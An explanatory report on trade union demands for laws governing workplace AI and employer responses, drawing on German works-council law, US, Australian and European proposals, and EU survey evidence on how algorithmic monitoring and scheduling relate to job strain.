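# Union demands for laws on workplace AI, and the evidence on what such laws do

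## What workplace AI is and how a law could change it

Workplace AI means artificial intelligence that does work tasks, or that hires, directs, monitors, assesses or dismisses the people who do them. Trade unions in many countries have asked their governments to legislate on it because they fear it will split up jobs, speed up work, monitor workers or replace them. Employers tend to reply that such laws will hold back a useful technology. Both sides are predicting how a law would affect workplaces, and their predictions are hard to judge without knowing what the software does there and what powers a law can give the people who work with it.

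### One call centre, three uses of AI

Call centres use AI in every way that unions worry about. *AI in contact centers*, a study of frontline service work, covers chatbots and voicebots that talk to customers, software for back-office tasks, and tools for remote monitoring, coaching and scheduling. An invented woman who answers the phone for an electricity company will serve as an example here. Real customer-service workers have encountered each of the tools she does.

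Her employer starts with software that does tasks, transcribing each call as it happens and filling in part of the form she has to file afterwards. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 workers who had such a tool at a Chinese power-grid hotline. They liked the transcript. It caught addresses and ID numbers that customers read out too fast, and one worker whose headset had failed read the customer's half of the conversation off the screen and carried on. But it also split up phone numbers, handled strong accents poorly, and could stop recording ten or fifteen minutes into a half-hour call. The pre-filled text needed so much trimming that one interviewee thought typing the note from scratch might be quicker. Thirteen interviews at one site are thin evidence about call centres in general, but they illustrate this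 use of AI, in which workers keep their jobs and spend some of their former typing time checking the software's notes.

Then the employer adds software that scores the same calls. This is algorithmic management, meaning software that does part of a manager's job, such as allocating tasks, setting shifts or rating performance. It need not involve AI. In *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025) found no settled definition of the term and pointed out that some systems run on fixed if-then rules. A law restricted to machine learning would therefore leave out a plain scheduling program, though the workers whose shifts it sets might not notice the difference. Riso and colleagues also distinguish software that makes decisions itself from software that advises a manager.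 The EU's rules for platform work cover both, which in their view makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by having someone approve the software's recommendations without properly reviewing them.

Some workplace AI tools do tasks and others manage people, but a tool bought to help with work can also be used to monitor staff. Ameenah Salaam of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), an American union, described both kinds in a statement to the US Senate. Some new call-centre tools write transcripts and summaries, she said, while others automate surveillance and coaching. In November 2026 ÖGB (2026), the Austrian trade union federation, objected to "Smart Reports", a new function from the AI company Anthropic that lets firms analyse how their staff use AI, including which uses count as inefficient or private. Under certain settings, it can link the results to individual employees.

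In the last step, the employer lets AI answer customers on its own. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied this step at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI system that handled standard chats from start to finish, while 345 others worked without it. The supervisors took over when an algorithm flagged trouble or they noticed it themselves, and they still handled the non-standard chats. Chats got shorter, but customers gave considerably lower ratings to those the system was eligible to handle. Supervisors fixed technical failures fairly well, but when the algorithm alerted them to a customer who was already angry, they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions.

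With the models of 2024, the system was eligible for fewer than a tenth of all chats. The experiment involved no layoffs. The system took over people's part in particular chats, and a company's managers decide separately how many people to keep.

### What can go wrong without a layoff

Unions use three terms for the harm they have in mind short of dismissal, and all three are easy to blur.

Fragmentation of work is the splitting of a job into smaller tasks, shorter engagements or separate contracts, so that no one does the whole job. VTHC, the union federation of the Australian state of Victoria, described two ways this can happen in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. In what it calls task loss, automation takes over some duties and leaves a narrower job. In task breakdown, the employer divides one trained person's duties among several cheaper and less secure workers, usually outside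 the firm. VTHC uses the word fragmentation only for the result of task breakdown. Its example of task loss is a factory that uses surveillance data to work out, to the second, whether automating a task would be profitable. Full automation means layoffs, but VTHC thinks partial automation is more likely, in which case everyone stays but does less varied work.

Work can also be fragmented before AI arrives, as it was at Taobao. The company's roughly 38,000 service workers were already independent remote gig workers, and it paid them per chat, with a bonus multiplier for quality. The AI system divided the work further by splitting the chats between itself and people.

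Work intensification is more effort or output in the same working time. Jeanna Schow, a union officer with 23 years' experience of call-centre technology, told a briefing for US senators that automated feedback tools had accelerated the work and increased stress, according to CWA District 2-13's *CWAer Brings AI Expertise to Senate Briefing*. Her account is about people who still have their jobs. It is testimony from one side, so it can show that the problem occurs but not how often. In the Taobao experiment, by contrast, Alibaba paid its workers for an eligible chat whether the AI or the worker resolved it, and the workers with AI switched away from their harder chats less often. If the company had cut the rate for chats that the AI resolved and changed nothing else, workers using the same software would have had to handle more chats for the same money. Whether the software intensified work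 therefore depended on the pay rule as much as on the technology.

Job quality is the broadest of these terms. It covers pay, security, pace, autonomy, safety, health and use of skills, and some of these can improve while others get worse. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another field experiment at Alibaba, AI suggested replies for workers to use, and about 64% of those surveyed agreed that the suggestions were good. That figure reflects their opinion of the tool and doesn't show whether their pay or security changed. The woman at the electricity company might like the transcript, hate the scoring and worry about the chatbot, even with her contract unchanged. A law that applied only to layoffs would not address any of these effects.

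### Four ways to give workers a say

Laws can ban a practice, but many of the rules that unions ask for instead give workers some say in it. How much say they give varies widely, and Germany's Works Constitution Act, available in English from the German legal database juris, contains examples from the weakest to the strongest.

An individual right belongs to one employee, who has to use it herself. Under sections 81 to 84 of the Act, the employer must tell her about planned technical changes and how they will affect her job. She can ask how her pay is calculated, read her personnel file and lodge a complaint. So she can find out why her call score is low, but she can't make the employer score calls differently.

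Consultation requires an employer to inform workers or their representatives and hear their views before deciding, but not to reach agreement with them. Section 90 requires it for new working procedures, early enough for objections to influence the plan. Under section 102, a dismissal is void if the employer did not consult the works council first, but an employer who has consulted may give notice even if the council objects.

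Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and one or more employers that ends in a binding agreement, so what workers get depends on what their union can win. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Equitable Growth, 2026) draws on a 2025 survey in which two-fifths of American union members reported contract provisions on such tools. German law separates collective bargaining from the works council, which under section 77 cannot make agreements on pay or other conditions that collective agreements normally set, unless the collective agreement allows it.

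Codetermination is the right of worker representatives to share in a decision, so management cannot proceed without their agreement or a ruling. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* simplifies this to say that the employer "can only act if the works council agrees".

### The German works council and its power over software

A works council is a body that a workplace's employees elect, with rights set by law, and it is separate from a trade union. Its main power over workplace AI comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act, which gives it codetermination over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The provision does not mention AI but can cover it, because Germany's Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "suitable for", as Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer* explains. The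 rule therefore applies whatever the employer intends. PwC's *Koalitionspaket Juli 2026* (2026) concludes that it covers nearly all IT systems. In a case described in SHRM's *Germany*, a branch's works council tried to stop staff from using a headset system that did not identify individual users. The Federal Labour Court treated the system as a matter for codetermination but ruled that the power lay with the general works council, because the issue reached beyond the one branch.

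The electricity company needs the council's agreement before it starts using the call-scoring software, and very probably before it uses the transcription tool too, since a record of every call is a record of how each person handles calls. If the two sides can't agree, either may go to a conciliation committee under section 76. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair. If they can't agree on one, the labour court appoints the chair. The committee first votes without the chair. If the vote is tied, it resumes discussion and votes again with the chair. Its decision takes the place of an agreement, and the employer pays the costs.

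Codetermination is not quite a veto, because an employer with a reasonable plan can eventually get it past a hostile council. Much of the council's bargaining power comes from the time this takes. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, warns that a council can ask a court to halt a rollout, or to suspend a system already running, until the process is complete. PwC also reports frequent delays, though this is an adviser's impression rather than a measurement. The council can use its right to shape how an employer monitors workers, but not to demand a tool the employer doesn't want.

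Germany's Works Council Modernisation Act, in force since 18 June 2021 according to Global Workplace Insider's *The New German Works Council Modernization Act* (2021), added AI to the older statute in three places. The most practical change concerns outside experts. A council may normally call on one only as far as its duties require, which can lead to disputes over whether they do. When the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law now treats an expert as necessary, although the council must still agree the details with the employer. The second change adds AI to the working procedures on which the employer must consult the council. The third makes clear that guidelines for hiring, transfer and dismissal still need the council's approval when AI helps to draft them. The Act did not create a general right of codetermination over AI, and a council's strongest power still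 depends on whether the software can monitor people.

The council has much more power over scoring than over the replacement of workers. If the company decides to have chatbots take most of the calls and to close half the centre, it must inform the council and negotiate, but Covington notes that the council cannot enforce an agreement on whether and how the cuts happen. It can enforce only a social plan, which typically compensates the workers who lose out.

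These powers may change. In July the German government promised in *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) to make it simpler and faster to introduce software and updates "in line with" codetermination rights, and it asked employers and unions for proposals. By December the national union and employer confederations had a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

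### From a rule to an outcome

Two outcomes matter for judging rules like these. The first is adoption, meaning whether, how widely and how fast firms use a technology, and the second is what happens to the workers. One can change without the other. A codetermination right could leave the electricity company using the same scoring software, but only for coaching. It could also slow adoption so much that the company gives up on transcription as well, and the woman on the phone goes back to typing.

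A rule improves things for her only if four conditions hold. First, it has to cover her case. Section 87 protects employees, so independent gig workers like those at Taobao would probably fall outside it, and employees whose workplace has never elected a council have nobody to use it for them. Second, the employer has to comply, which depends partly on someone noticing when it doesn't. Third, management has to behave differently, because an employer can hand over every document, attend every meeting and still carry on as before. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* describes some employers who used AI assessments of calls only for coaching and others who fed them straight into performance evaluations, where the context tended to get lost. A duty to disclose the software would apply equally to both. Fourth, the change has to leave workers better off. Taking the scores out of her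 evaluation does little for her if her employer raises the target for calls per hour the next month.

If each link in this chain held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, the rule would help in about one case in four. These numbers are made up, but they show how a law can look strong on paper and be followed fairly well, yet have a small average effect.

That effect is hard to measure. Suppose a survey found that people in workplaces with a works council felt less stress from AI than people in workplaces without one. The council might be the reason, but employees elect councils in some places and not in others, and the places that have them may be larger, richer or better run, and treat their staff better for those reasons. The bias can also go the other way, if people organise because new software already threatens them. The effect of a rule is the difference between what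 happened to workers under it and what would have happened to the same workers without it, and nobody can observe the second outcome. Wang and colleagues could estimate this difference for Taobao's AI system because chance decided which workers got it. Legislators rarely assign rights at random, so researchers look for something close to that. One candidate is a legal threshold. Under section 95, a German council can demand selection guidelines only in establishments with more than 500 employees, and a site with 505 people is probably much like a site with 495 in other respects. Another candidate is the date on which a law takes effect, but it is less reliable because plenty of other things change in the same year.

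## What unions ask governments to legislate, and what employers answer

Unions are asking for new laws in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, which have nothing like the German works council's power over monitoring software. PYMNTS reported that the UC Berkeley Labor Center counted more than 350 US state bills on workplace technology in 2025. Unions have had some success, including in September 2026, when California's governor signed workplace AI bills that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored. Most of their demands, which range from a letter telling workers about new software to a share of the profits it brings in, have not become law.

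### What employers would have to do

The lightest duty is to tell workers what software the firm uses. The California federation and the Teamsters sponsored a bill to require this, AB 1898. Its March 2026 version required employers to give at least 90 days' written notice before deploying any "workplace AI tool", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1898* (2026), an analysis for legislators. The term covered both automated decision systems and AI-based surveillance.

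New Jersey's proposed FAIR Act would require employers to get an independent impact assessment before using software to monitor workers or make decisions about them, according to *Not Fired by a Robot*, a lawyer's section-by-section account (Gelman, 2026). If the electricity company from the last section were in New Jersey, it would have to file the assessment of its call-scoring tool in a public registry and give the phone worker and her union 60 days' written notice. The state's union federation began campaigning for the bill in September 2026. In November, an Assembly committee heard unions and business groups argue over it but did not vote (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*).

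New York's unions also want employers to disclose AI's effects. In its *Legislative Alert* (2026), the New York State AFL-CIO backed a bill that would require employers with 50 or more workers to report to the state each year on how AI had affected their workforce. According to LexisNexis, firms would have to count the people they had hired, fired or replaced wholly or partly because of AI, and those whose hours had changed. Both chambers have passed the bill. The reports would come too late to help the phone worker dispute her scores, but legislators could see how many jobs like hers had been lost, if employers were candid about the reason.

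A stronger duty would require employers to consult workers, or reach agreement with them, before introducing the software. In *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025), the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) called for employers to conclude AI Implementation Agreements with their workforce, with guarantees on job security, retraining, privacy and openness about the technology. A new National AI Authority and a national AI Act would back up these agreements, and a company without one would lose access to government contracts and research incentives. Australian employers must already consult workers, but only once they have decided to introduce AI that is likely to change people's jobs. The ACTU reminded them of this duty in *AI* (2026) and added that many union agreements require talks before the decision.

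Some unions want to be involved even earlier, in publicly funded research. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its statement of principles, that workers and unions should take part whenever taxpayers fund AI research. Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) wants workers represented in the governance of the public bodies that fund British research, so that less of the money goes into automation designed only to cut jobs. It makes this demand in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, its evidence to a parliamentary committee.

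Nearly every union text asks for human review, a requirement that a person check, or be able to overturn, a decision that software makes or recommends. The FAIR Act's slogan is that no one should be fired by a robot. In an AFL-CIO survey of 1,200 workers, 95% wanted people, not AI, to decide on hiring, firing and pay (Hsu, 2026, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*). The result is unsurprising, and it is little evidence of what workers would give up to get such a law.

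These rules differ in how strictly they limit automated decisions. California's legislature approved a bill that stops employers from relying "solely" on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). To stop managers from rubber-stamping the software's choices, the bill also requires human verification when software assists with the decision. The New Jersey bill forbids decisions based "exclusively or determinatively" on AI and requires trained reviewers with the authority to override it. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2026) would go further by prohibiting automated systems for significant decisions such as discipline and dismissal. In its reply to the European Commission on a planned Quality Jobs Act, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) asks for workers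 themselves to have the right to challenge and overrule automated decisions.

CUPE also has one of the strictest positions on surveillance. It asked the Canadian government to use a pending privacy bill to prohibit continuous surveillance, any monitoring during breaks or after hours, and facial or emotion recognition at work. The bill's privacy rules would apply only to industries under federal jurisdiction, such as ports, airlines, banks and telecoms. The FAIR Act would leave most monitoring during working hours legal. It would bar employers from tracking people off duty, putting monitoring software on their personal devices, or setting quotas likely to significantly harm their health. Employers also couldn't punish anyone based solely on data from a keystroke logger or idle-time tracker. The electricity company could therefore still score every call in New Jersey, while under CUPE's rule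 it would have to argue that doing so is not continuous surveillance.

California legislators also worry about employers using monitoring data to train AI. *AB 2027* (2026), the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of another bill, describes employers using data on workers in this way. A call centre, for example, could use recordings of a phone worker's calls to train the chatbot that replaces her.

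Job protection is usually weaker than the slogans suggest. The AFL-CIO asks for advance notice of job cuts, income support, retraining and help in finding new work, all of which assume that the cuts go ahead. The FAIR Act is most generous to public employees. If AI displaces them, they would get at least a year of severance pay and health coverage, or two years after five years' service, and their employers would have to bargain over any system likely to reduce employment. Private-sector phone workers would get neither right. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a Minnesota proposal to keep workers who lose their jobs to AI on the payroll for 90 days and give them access to retraining. The ACTU's job-security guarantees could offer more, depending on what each workforce negotiates.

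Unions also want a share of the gains from AI. The ETUC wants the Quality Jobs Act to require mechanisms for sharing AI profits, for example through shorter hours without loss of pay or higher wages. The TUC calls this a "digital dividend" and would pursue it through more collective bargaining, higher taxes on wealth and capital gains, and worker representatives in a third of board seats at companies with more than 250 employees. A notice rule can name the software it covers, but nobody has a good way to tell how much of a company's profit came from AI, which may be why the TUC's remedies would apply whatever the source of the profit.

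Fragmentation gets less attention than surveillance or dismissal. The ETUC covers it mostly in a separate chapter on subcontracting and labour intermediaries, where it also calls for binding EU law. The TUC says platform workers have little redress when companies refuse to recognise them as employees, and it wants to close the loopholes that allow this. If the electricity company split the phone worker's job among freelancers, rules about who counts as an employee would probably matter more to them than rules about AI.

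### Why a law and not a contract

Unions can also ask for most of these things at the bargaining table. Their case for legislation rests on three claims:

1. Union contracts reach too few workers.
2. Workers without a union can't win these protections on their own.
3. A firm that protects its workers voluntarily will lose business to firms that don't.

The claim about coverage is true in the United States, where nearly 90% of workers have no union. Outside construction, 5.9% of private-sector workers were unionised in 2025, according to official figures in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The argument is much weaker in countries where industry-wide agreements also cover people who have never joined a union.

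Because collective bargaining coverage is low, most American workers need some other source of protection, though not necessarily a law about AI. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief the Economic Policy Institute think tank worked on with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, recommends the PRO Act, a general bill to make organising easier. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) favours bargaining for whole industries, as does the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026), which adds boards that set industry standards. All of these proposals need legislation too, so the choice is partly between a law that sets the rules on AI and one that gives more workers the power to negotiate them.

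Some AI laws would also leave the coverage problem unsolved, because a duty to consult a union does not help workers in a workplace without one. Rights to notice, to appeal to a human reviewer and to sue can cover workers who have no representative, and the FAIR Act includes all three.

The claim about the lone worker rests on unequal power. *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a letter to Congress published by the Economic Policy Institute, describes "persistent power imbalances in the labor market that favor employers". Its signatories include the AFL-CIO and several large unions. Walton argued in testimony to a US House committee that employers who fail to be open with staff and involve them in adopting such tools "will lose good employees", which is a reason to think that the market restrains employers anyway.

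Walton's argument works for people who know about the software and can easily find another job. Workers often lack that knowledge, and they are unlikely to resign over a scoring rule they have never seen. The ETUC cites an EU survey in which 62% of respondents were aware that their employer used digital technology to manage them, but only 18% had received a detailed explanation of it. Disclosure alone might be enough for a software engineer in short supply, who can find another job more easily than a call-centre worker. The unions' claim is therefore strongest for the workers whom employers can replace most easily.

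Laws that depend on individuals to enforce them have the same weakness, because a worker who is afraid to complain to her manager probably won't sue her employer either. The FAIR Act accounts for this by letting workers bring representative actions on behalf of others in the same situation.

The ACTU argues that the agreements would protect good employers, who already consult properly, from competitors by holding those competitors to the same standard. The same press release says research shows that AI raises productivity when employers involve and protect their workers. These claims are in tension, because if every protection paid for itself, careful firms would be beating careless ones and would hardly need a law to protect them.

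Both claims can be true if they apply to different protections. Asking phone workers whether a transcription tool can cope with strong accents probably pays for itself, but guaranteeing their jobs after a chatbot has taken over half the calls probably loses the firm money. The fear of being undercut is therefore a better argument for legislating on job security, severance and the pace of work than for legislating on consultation. The gains from consultation may still come too late for managers with quarterly targets.

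States and countries also compete. Even if a New Jersey law covers every call centre in the state, the electricity company can move the work to Ohio. Unions usually respond by asking for rules that cover a wider area, which is one reason the American letter calls for federal legislation and the ETUC for an EU law.

Two further points favour contracts. Robert Bruno, a labour scholar at the University of Illinois, said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* that new protections have historically needed pressure in individual workplaces before they reached state or federal policy. On that view, unions use contracts to find out which rules work. Contracts are also renegotiated when they expire, whereas a statute can stay unchanged as the software changes. The letter to Congress acknowledges this risk, warning that a rigid federal framework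 would soon be obsolete. Its signatories want federal law to set a minimum that states can improve on.

### What employers answer

The US Chamber of Commerce set out its objections in testimony in October 2026, when New York City Council was considering ten AI bills (Tomkowitz 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The bills covered AI in general, including chatbots and advertising, so not all of its objections apply to the workplace.

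The Chamber's main complaint is cost. It warned of "significant compliance burdens without commensurate benefits for consumers", and of "substantial litigation risk" where fines, private lawsuits and rewards for whistleblowers overlap. A law meant for workers should be judged by its benefits to them rather than to consumers, but the litigation risk is easy to see in the FAIR Act. The bill would fine employers $1,000 to $5,000 per affected employee for a first knowing and wilful violation. A call centre that deliberately put 500 people under unlawful monitoring could face up to $2.5 million in fines before any of them sued, and those who sued could seek extra damages of up to 200%. The AFL-CIO answers that penalties should be heavy enough to make employers "think twice" before using harmful systems.

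Both sides expect penalties to deter. Employers add that a firm may also hesitate to use a harmless tool if it can't tell whether the law covers it, which is why they argue so much about definitions. The Chamber said that broad definitions could capture "routine software tools", and the California Chamber of Commerce also objected to the definitions in AB 1898, according to Citizen Portal. Unions have reason to want definitions that cover plain scheduling programs too, but the cost to employers of a broad definition depends on the duty. A broad definition makes more sense for a notice requirement than for an audit, because telling staff about a spreadsheet formula costs almost nothing, while paying for an independent assessment of one would be absurd.

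Notice periods also cause delays. Ninety days is not long for a system that a company will use for ten years, but AI suppliers change their models every few months. If each change counted as a new tool, the electricity company could spend most of the year waiting for notice periods to end.

Business groups also predict lost productivity. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, told state legislators that the answer to changing jobs was not "to slow innovation through overly restrictive policies". The TUC denies that workers hold AI back. It argues that British firms have adopted AI widely but shallowly, largely because they leave workers out of the decisions, and that staff can tell managers where a tool will help and where it will make mistakes. It also doubts AI's productivity gains, citing a 2025 experiment by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with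 AI. That experiment tested tools from early 2025 and is a poor guide to the much stronger ones of late 2026, but the TUC's point about staff knowledge doesn't depend on it. The TUC is describing the benefits of involving workers well, though, and a law can require employers to involve workers without ensuring that they do it well.

Employers say some of the proposals duplicate existing law. The Chamber told New York City to check whether it needed its bills, now that the state had passed the RAISE Act. That act concerns the safety of the most advanced AI models, so it would not duplicate a rule on call scoring. The objection is stronger in Europe, where the EU already has an AI Act and the GDPR, its data protection law. According to the ETUC, the European Commission's consultation paper described these laws as a comprehensive framework for digital technology at work. The ETUC disagrees.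 It points out that the AI Act classes many workplace systems as high-risk but lets companies assess themselves, requires them only to inform workers, and gives labour inspectors no role. It adds that EU rules on platform work may now protect a courier better than an office employee managed by similar software.

Finally, employers dislike rules that differ from place to place. The Chamber said that most small businesses in New York were concerned about a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws, and that the city's bills could add to the confusion. Employers and unions both want a federal law, but they disagree on whether states could go beyond it. The letter to Congress says federal law must be "a floor, not a ceiling", which would give every worker minimum protections but still let rules vary by state. A ceiling would give companies one set of rules, but it would override stricter state laws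 that unions have already won.

### Where unions disagree

American unions are openly divided over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Construction unions have benefited greatly from them. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reported that data centres accounted for at least half the hours worked by one electricians' branch in the Washington area, and that a boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania had gone from no new apprentices in four years to a class of more than 200. These unions have lobbied against a proposed moratorium in Maine and tougher standards in Illinois.

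Unions disagree about whether to slow data-centre construction. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to it until Congress passed safeguards on workplace AI. Bloomberg Law reported that about half a dozen union leaders stood with him, but only the leaders of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown. The teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten also attended but later said that her union wanted safeguards, not a moratorium. The electricians' union urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby against any ban.

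This dispute is more about tactics than about workplace rules. A moratorium would give Congress a reason to act, but construction workers would bear the cost. Opposing one does not mean that an electrician objects to human review of dismissals. In June the AFL-CIO's convention adopted a resolution that asked for both union labour on data-centre projects and more safeguards on AI at work. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said that it fell short. She wants all the unions to work out together how to build AI around people from the start, instead of reacting to it and adding labour provisions afterwards.

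Unions also differ on whether they want a say over AI or the power to refuse it, and sometimes a single union's text supports both readings. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler says the federation is not trying to block AI, and the FAIR Act NJ campaigners say in *AI is changing the workplace* (2026) that their bill does not prohibit it. Yet the AFL-CIO's principles refer to people's power to shape "how, when and if new technology is deployed", and power over "if" amounts to a veto. The ACTU's announcement describes its agreements first as a way to compel employers to consult, and then as something employers must reach with their workforce. A duty to reach agreement would amount to a veto, since the announcement provides for no body like Germany's conciliation committee to settle a deadlock. The threat to withhold public money suggests, however, that a company could go ahead without an agreement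 if it was willing to forgo that money.

CUPE wants the law to ban the technologies it considers most dangerous. For everything else, it asks for notice, consultation and, where AI affects jobs or conditions, negotiation over the impact. The TUC wants to extend the statutory right to bargain to new technology, which would require employers to negotiate but not to agree. In the United States, Hsu reported that a nurses' union has got some hospitals to negotiate over software that calculates how many hours of nursing a patient needs, but has not been able to stop hospitals from using such systems.

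## Surveys of workers and firms: does AI worsen working conditions?

Unions disagree about whether to refuse AI or bargain over it, but they mostly agree that it is making work worse. The laws they want are worthwhile only if that is true or likely to become true. The main evidence comes from large surveys, which partly support the unions' view. Workers monitored and directed by software report more pressure and less freedom than other workers, though the gap depends on what the software does. People who use AI for their own tasks mostly say it helps them. None of these surveys tests an AI law, and many of the questions are about software in general, with or without AI.

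### How many workers software manages

For its 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, Eurofound interviewed more than 36,600 people face to face in 35 countries. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one determined their working hours. These practices were most common in finance, telecoms and IT, and transport. The threshold for being counted was low, as Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector* (2026) includes workers for whom a program does these things "to either a large extent or some extent".

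The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran a larger survey called AIM-WORK in late 2024 and early 2025, interviewing 70,316 people by phone across all 27 member states. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that software monitored the working hours of 37% of workers, and for 24% it also allocated those hours automatically. More intrusive monitoring was rarer. Employers used cameras to monitor 14% of workers at their tasks and tracked the internet use of a similar share, according to the Joint Research Centre's short brief on the survey, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). Software allocated tasks to 21%.

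The two surveys roughly agree on task allocation, but on scheduling one figure is more than twice the other. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, noted that EU-wide surveys measure algorithmic management inconsistently. Eurofound's analysis covers only employees, which may explain some of the difference, but the wording of the questions probably matters more. If a supervisor at the electricity company has software draft the monthly roster and then swaps a few names, the phone worker might well agree that a system allocates her shifts automatically but deny that a program determines her hours. For scheduling, the share is therefore somewhere between one worker in ten and one in four.

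Surveys of firms give much higher figures, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses one tool on a few staff. Euronews (2025) reported a finding from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that eight in ten European firms use an automated tool to manage staff. The OECD's *AI and work* defines algorithmic management broadly enough to include a lot of ordinary office software.

The newest survey of firms is a Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion poll, of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives the headline figure, which combines AI of any kind with algorithmic management. The most common use was customer service. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36% of the companies using these tools monitored performance with them, which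 is about 15% of all the firms surveyed. Nine in ten companies said that people take the decisions, but a company is not the best judge of whether its managers are rubber-stamping the software's choices.

In the same poll, 49% of companies named legal uncertainty as an obstacle to wider use of AI, about as many as named high costs or a lack of expertise. A firm that can't tell whether a rule covers its scheduling program might welcome a clearer rule, even a demanding one, and the Commission says its planned Quality Jobs Act will provide that clarity. Employers who fear broad definitions would expect more uncertainty. The poll can't settle whether new rules would help or slow adoption, because it records what firms say holds them back, not what they did after a law changed.

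### Monitoring and pace go with the worst outcomes

Employees managed by software reported higher demands to Eurofound on almost every measure, with the largest differences in the amount of work, time pressure and emotional demands. They were also more likely to say that technology, performance targets or machines set their pace. Eurofound summarises this with the concept of job strain, which it defines as job demands that exceed resources such as autonomy, support and the chance to use one's skills.

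The three practices have different links to strain and health:

- Performance monitoring goes with more strain and, more consistently than the others, with poorer health and well-being.
- Automated scheduling has a similarly strong link to strain. But among people already in strained jobs, those with automated schedules fared slightly better on well-being, a result that only just reached statistical significance.
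- Automated task allocation has the weakest link to strain, and it made no difference to how badly strained employees fared.

Workers in strained jobs who were also monitored by software were more exhausted, had more conflict between work and family, and were less engaged in their work. The combined harm was greater than the separate effects of strain and monitoring added together, though Eurofound describes the extra harm as small. This suggests that monitoring makes bad jobs worse, and gives less reason to think that it ruins good ones.

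*Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani, 2026) finds that, in the AIM-WORK data, algorithmic management was associated overall with less autonomy, more stress and less ability to take breaks. The links to reduced discretion and more intense work were strongest where software regulated how people carried out tasks and how fast. Conditions tended to be worse for workers subject to several practices at once. But the size and even the direction of these links varied with the technology, and some tools were associated with better conditions on some measures.

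This need not contradict Eurofound's mild result for task allocation, because allocating a task is different from directing it. A system that sends billing questions to one phone worker and complaints to another allocates tasks. If it also connects each worker's next call two seconds after the last one ends, it directs their work by setting the pace, and they can no longer decide when to take a short break.

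Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also grouped workers by the combination of practices they faced. About 39% used no digital tools, or used them without monitoring or algorithmic management. The largest group, 42%, faced only mild forms of these practices. Another 7%, mostly in sectors like mining, transport and logistics, faced "physical platformisation", in which devices such as cameras or GPS track where people are and software directs their work. About 2% faced all the main forms at once. These last two groups, a little under a tenth of EU workers, reported more stress and less autonomy and flexibility.

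Another 9% had informational platformisation, in which software tracks their activity on computers or phones and also evaluates them. It is most common in finance and insurance, and it showed no significant link to worse conditions. This result is a problem for unions, because the phone worker with scored calls belongs in this group. One possible explanation for the difference from Eurofound's findings is that the group includes well-paid analysts with plenty of autonomy as well as people on a complaints line, so an average could hide harm to those with strained jobs. This is a guess, and call scoring may instead do less damage than its critics believe.

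If these associations are causal, they support rules about specific practices more than rules that treat all management software alike. The FAIR Act's limits on harmful quotas and CUPE's proposed ban on continuous surveillance target pace and monitoring, which have the strongest links to harm. The surveys offer less support for heavy legal duties on software that only assigns workers their next task.

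### Hardly anyone measures fragmentation

The surveys provide much less evidence on whether AI splits up jobs. The nearest measure is Eurofound's question about whether technology has created or removed tasks. Of the three practices Eurofound studied, automated task allocation was the strongest predictor of both changes, and also of more interaction with colleagues. So the software seems to be associated with changes in jobs, but not necessarily with narrower ones. If the phone worker stopped filling in forms and started handling difficult complaints, she would report that technology had removed some tasks and created others, and her job might have become more varied.

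A survey of employees will also miss much of what unions mean by fragmentation. When an employer divides one trained person's duties among several freelancers, an analysis restricted to employees excludes the freelancers. If the trained person is dismissed, they no longer have the job the survey asks about, so the sample is left with people whose jobs were not divided.

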